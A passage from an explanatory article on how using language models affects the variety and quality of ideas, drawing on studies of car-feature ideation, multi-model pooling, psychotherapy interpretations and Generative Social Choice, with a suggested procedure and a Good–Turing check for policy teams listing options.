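*Partnering with Generative AI* also compared several ways of working with a model on an idea. In the main experiment, 486 people in Britain thought of new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. Experts from a car manufacturer rated the ideas, and the researchers measured diversity as the average distance of ideas from the centre of their group's pool.

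| How people used GPT-4.1 | Idea quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.68 | 0.343 |
| It rewrote their idea once | 3.11 | 0.309 |
| It offered suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 |
| It asked questions | 2.96 | 0.379 |
| Ordinary chat | 2.70 | 0.378 |

Having the model rewrite people's ideas produced the best ideas but the least varied pool. Having it ask questions improved quality without this loss of variety, although the model also supplied facts and analogies. For example, one participant wanted to use car cameras for video calls. The model mentioned that the cameras worked in low light and infrared, and the participant turned the idea into a security system. In a sample of conversations, 90% of people whose ideas the model rewrote accepted the result without developing it further.

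The advantage of questions over rewriting may be exaggerated here, because people in the rewriting group could enter only ten words, which left the model more to fill in. A second experiment, with 640 people and a product-design task, gave every group the same word limit. Questions again led to more varied ideas than a single rewrite, but not more varied than several rounds of rewriting. They led to less varied ideas than ordinary chat.

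Ordinary chat kept ideas varied in both experiments but didn't improve their quality. The researchers think some of that variety came from people straying from the task. Questions may therefore be the best compromise, but they require more mental effort, which people in the first experiment rated at 60 out of 100, compared with 41 for a single rewrite.

### How much does a second model add?

Terwiesch and colleagues pooled product ideas from four companies' models and got a diversity score of 0.763, compared with 0.756 for the best single model of the four. The four models' separate scores average about 0.736, so pooling mainly helps people who don't know which model is best. That can be valuable because a single model can score much lower. OpenAI's o3-mini scored only 0.495 in the same tests because it kept suggesting desk organisers.

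Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared 18 open models on questions with many good answers. The score rewards answers that are both distinct and good, and is given as a percentage of the highest possible total. On real users' questions, the best model scored 23.8% with 50 answers, and the best two scored 25.6% with 25 each. On another set of questions, using two models lowered the score from 47.0% to 45.6%.

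Choosing the best model for each question would have raised the score to 33.0%, but nobody knows in advance which model that is. A program trained to predict the best model reached 26.3%.

Psychotherapy provides a test closer to value-laden decisions, because therapists can reasonably interpret the same case differently. Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, asked 16 models to interpret 15 invented cases. They measured variety with the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct texts based on how similar the texts are. For two texts with similarity *s*, it is

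$$V = \exp\left(-\frac{1+s}{2}\ln\frac{1+s}{2}-\frac{1-s}{2}\ln\frac{1-s}{2}\right)$$

The score is 1 if the texts are identical, 2 if they have nothing in common and about 1.38 if their similarity is 0.8. The 16 models scored 1.69 on average, while repeated answers from a single model scored 1.43. These numbers probably understate the variety, since interpretations of one case share much of their vocabulary. But the comparison suggests that 15 extra models added little variety. Which model disagreed most also depended on the rest of the panel, so a team can't rely on one particular model to dissent.

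Using several models may help more when the aim is to cover different political views. In the survey by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, eight models together covered far more viewpoints than any one of them alone.

An organisation that advises many others could also coordinate the suggestions it gives them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, generated research ideas for each of 95 AI researchers. They then chose one idea per person, favouring ideas that suited the person and penalising those close to an idea already chosen for someone else. The average similarity between each idea and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.663 to 0.608, with almost no loss of fit. However, they used a language model to judge the fit, and no researcher tried the ideas. A national body advising councils could do something similar, as long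 as it didn't give a town a worse suggestion just to make it different from the others.

### A shortlist that keeps minority views

When hundreds of residents comment on a school, somebody has to reduce their views to a short list. The Habermas Machine writes one statement for the whole group. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, propose writing several, with each view represented in proportion to its support. With 100 residents and five statements, their method works like this:

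1. Residents describe their views in their own words.
2. A language model looks for the statement that best satisfies some group of 20 residents, judged by the least satisfied of the 20.
3. That statement goes on the list, and those 20 residents leave the pool.
4. The model repeats the search among the remaining 80 residents, then 60, and so on until everyone has a statement.

The method guarantees what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. With *n* people and *k* statements, a list fails this standard if there is a group *S*, a possible statement $\alpha$ and a level of satisfaction $\theta$ such that

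$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k} \quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta > u_i(\omega(i)) \ \text{ for every } i \in S$$

Here $u_i$ is how well a statement represents person *i*, and $\omega(i)$ is the statement assigned to them. In other words, a group large enough to deserve a statement could have agreed on a good one, but every member was assigned a worse one.

The method rules this out because some member of the group must be the first to leave the pool. Until then the whole group is present, so the model could choose $\alpha$. It will choose another statement only if everyone who leaves with that statement, including this member, is satisfied to at least level $\theta$.

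If 60 residents want housing, 20 want a park and 20 want a preschool, the list should therefore contain three statements for housing and one for each of the others. Ten residents who want a day centre would not be guaranteed a statement, because they are fewer than 20. A list of ten statements would guarantee them one. Another weakness is that the guarantee ensures a good enough statement for at least one member of each large group, but not for all of them.

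It also assumes that the model predicts people's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. In tests, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. The method still did well in a trial on abortion policy, which used 100 Americans' views to write five statements. Of another 100 people, 84 said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The trial did not test whether such statements lead officials to consider more options.

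*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes this as the only method of its kind so far with provable guarantees of representation. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), also gives each opinion space in proportion to its support, so that a summary doesn't make a rare view look as common as a popular one. Proportional space is important for judging public opinion but matters less for finding options, where a council may want to read about a rare proposal in full.

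*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents play the stakeholders in a policy and debate it. Each agent has a demographic profile and a set of values, and must quote any argument it challenges. If the agents don't agree, the system reports the disagreement as a result instead of forcing a consensus. It also assesses each position against several standards, including the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

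This could stop a single recommendation from hiding a trade-off, but if a group is left out of the debate, its views can't be recovered later. If no agent represents disabled adults, for example, the report may not mention a day centre. The system may also understate real disagreement, as most of the AI groups in Flechtner's experiments did. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that the system's output can't replace consulting the population, and they don't test whether it helps officials consider more options.

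### A procedure for a policy team

Nobody has tested all of these steps together, but each one has some evidence behind it.

1. Define the decision and list the objectives without AI. In the INSEAD trial, MBA students' options had less strategic focus when a model helped formulate the problem. Research on value-focused thinking also shows that objectives help people find more and better options in personal decisions.
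2. Ask everyone to list options alone, in whichever language they prefer, before anyone consults a model. Dong and Yakura found that ideas stayed varied when people supplied them, but they tested this only on a creative task, writing metaphors.
3. Have the model ask questions about each proposal and supply facts, but keep the author's own reasons. Questions preserved variety better than a single rewrite, though again only in creative tasks, with car features and student products.
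4. Ask the model for a long list in one chat, based on the circumstances of different residents. Have it write short titles and make them more distinct before adding detail. These methods increased variety in product ideas, another creative task, and only when the model worked without people.
5. Consult someone with different knowledge before trying a second model. The evidence that people vary more than models comes mainly from creative tasks, but the small gain from extra models also appeared in the psychotherapy cases.
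6. Summarise public comments as several statements, and list rare proposals separately. Fish and colleagues tested the statements on a real policy question, abortion, but the separate list is a precaution against the method's limit on small groups.

### Checking the list

A team can check for narrowing by keeping everyone's original list and counting how often options repeat. It first needs to label each entry by what it proposes and whom it serves, so that two wordings of one option count once. The number of options that appear only once, divided by the total number of entries, then gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next entry will be new. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. Here is an invented example:

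| | Five colleagues | Five separate chats |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 20 |
| Different options | 13 | 7 |
| Options listed only once | 8 | 2 |
| Chance that the next entry is new | 40% | 10% |

A sixth colleague would be more likely to add something than another chat with the same prompt, which would probably repeat what the team already has. A low percentage doesn't prove that the list is complete, because colleagues who all overlook disabled adults will also repeat one another.

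The team should also compare the first option in each chat, as Deng and colleagues do. If four of five chats list housing first, it's worth changing the prompt before anyone reads the rest and anchors on housing.

After merging the lists, the team can write down whether each option that disappeared duplicated another or failed to meet an objective. It can then ask which option each affected group, such as neighbours, future pupils and disabled adults, might put first. If nobody on the team knows, the team needs to ask the people concerned.
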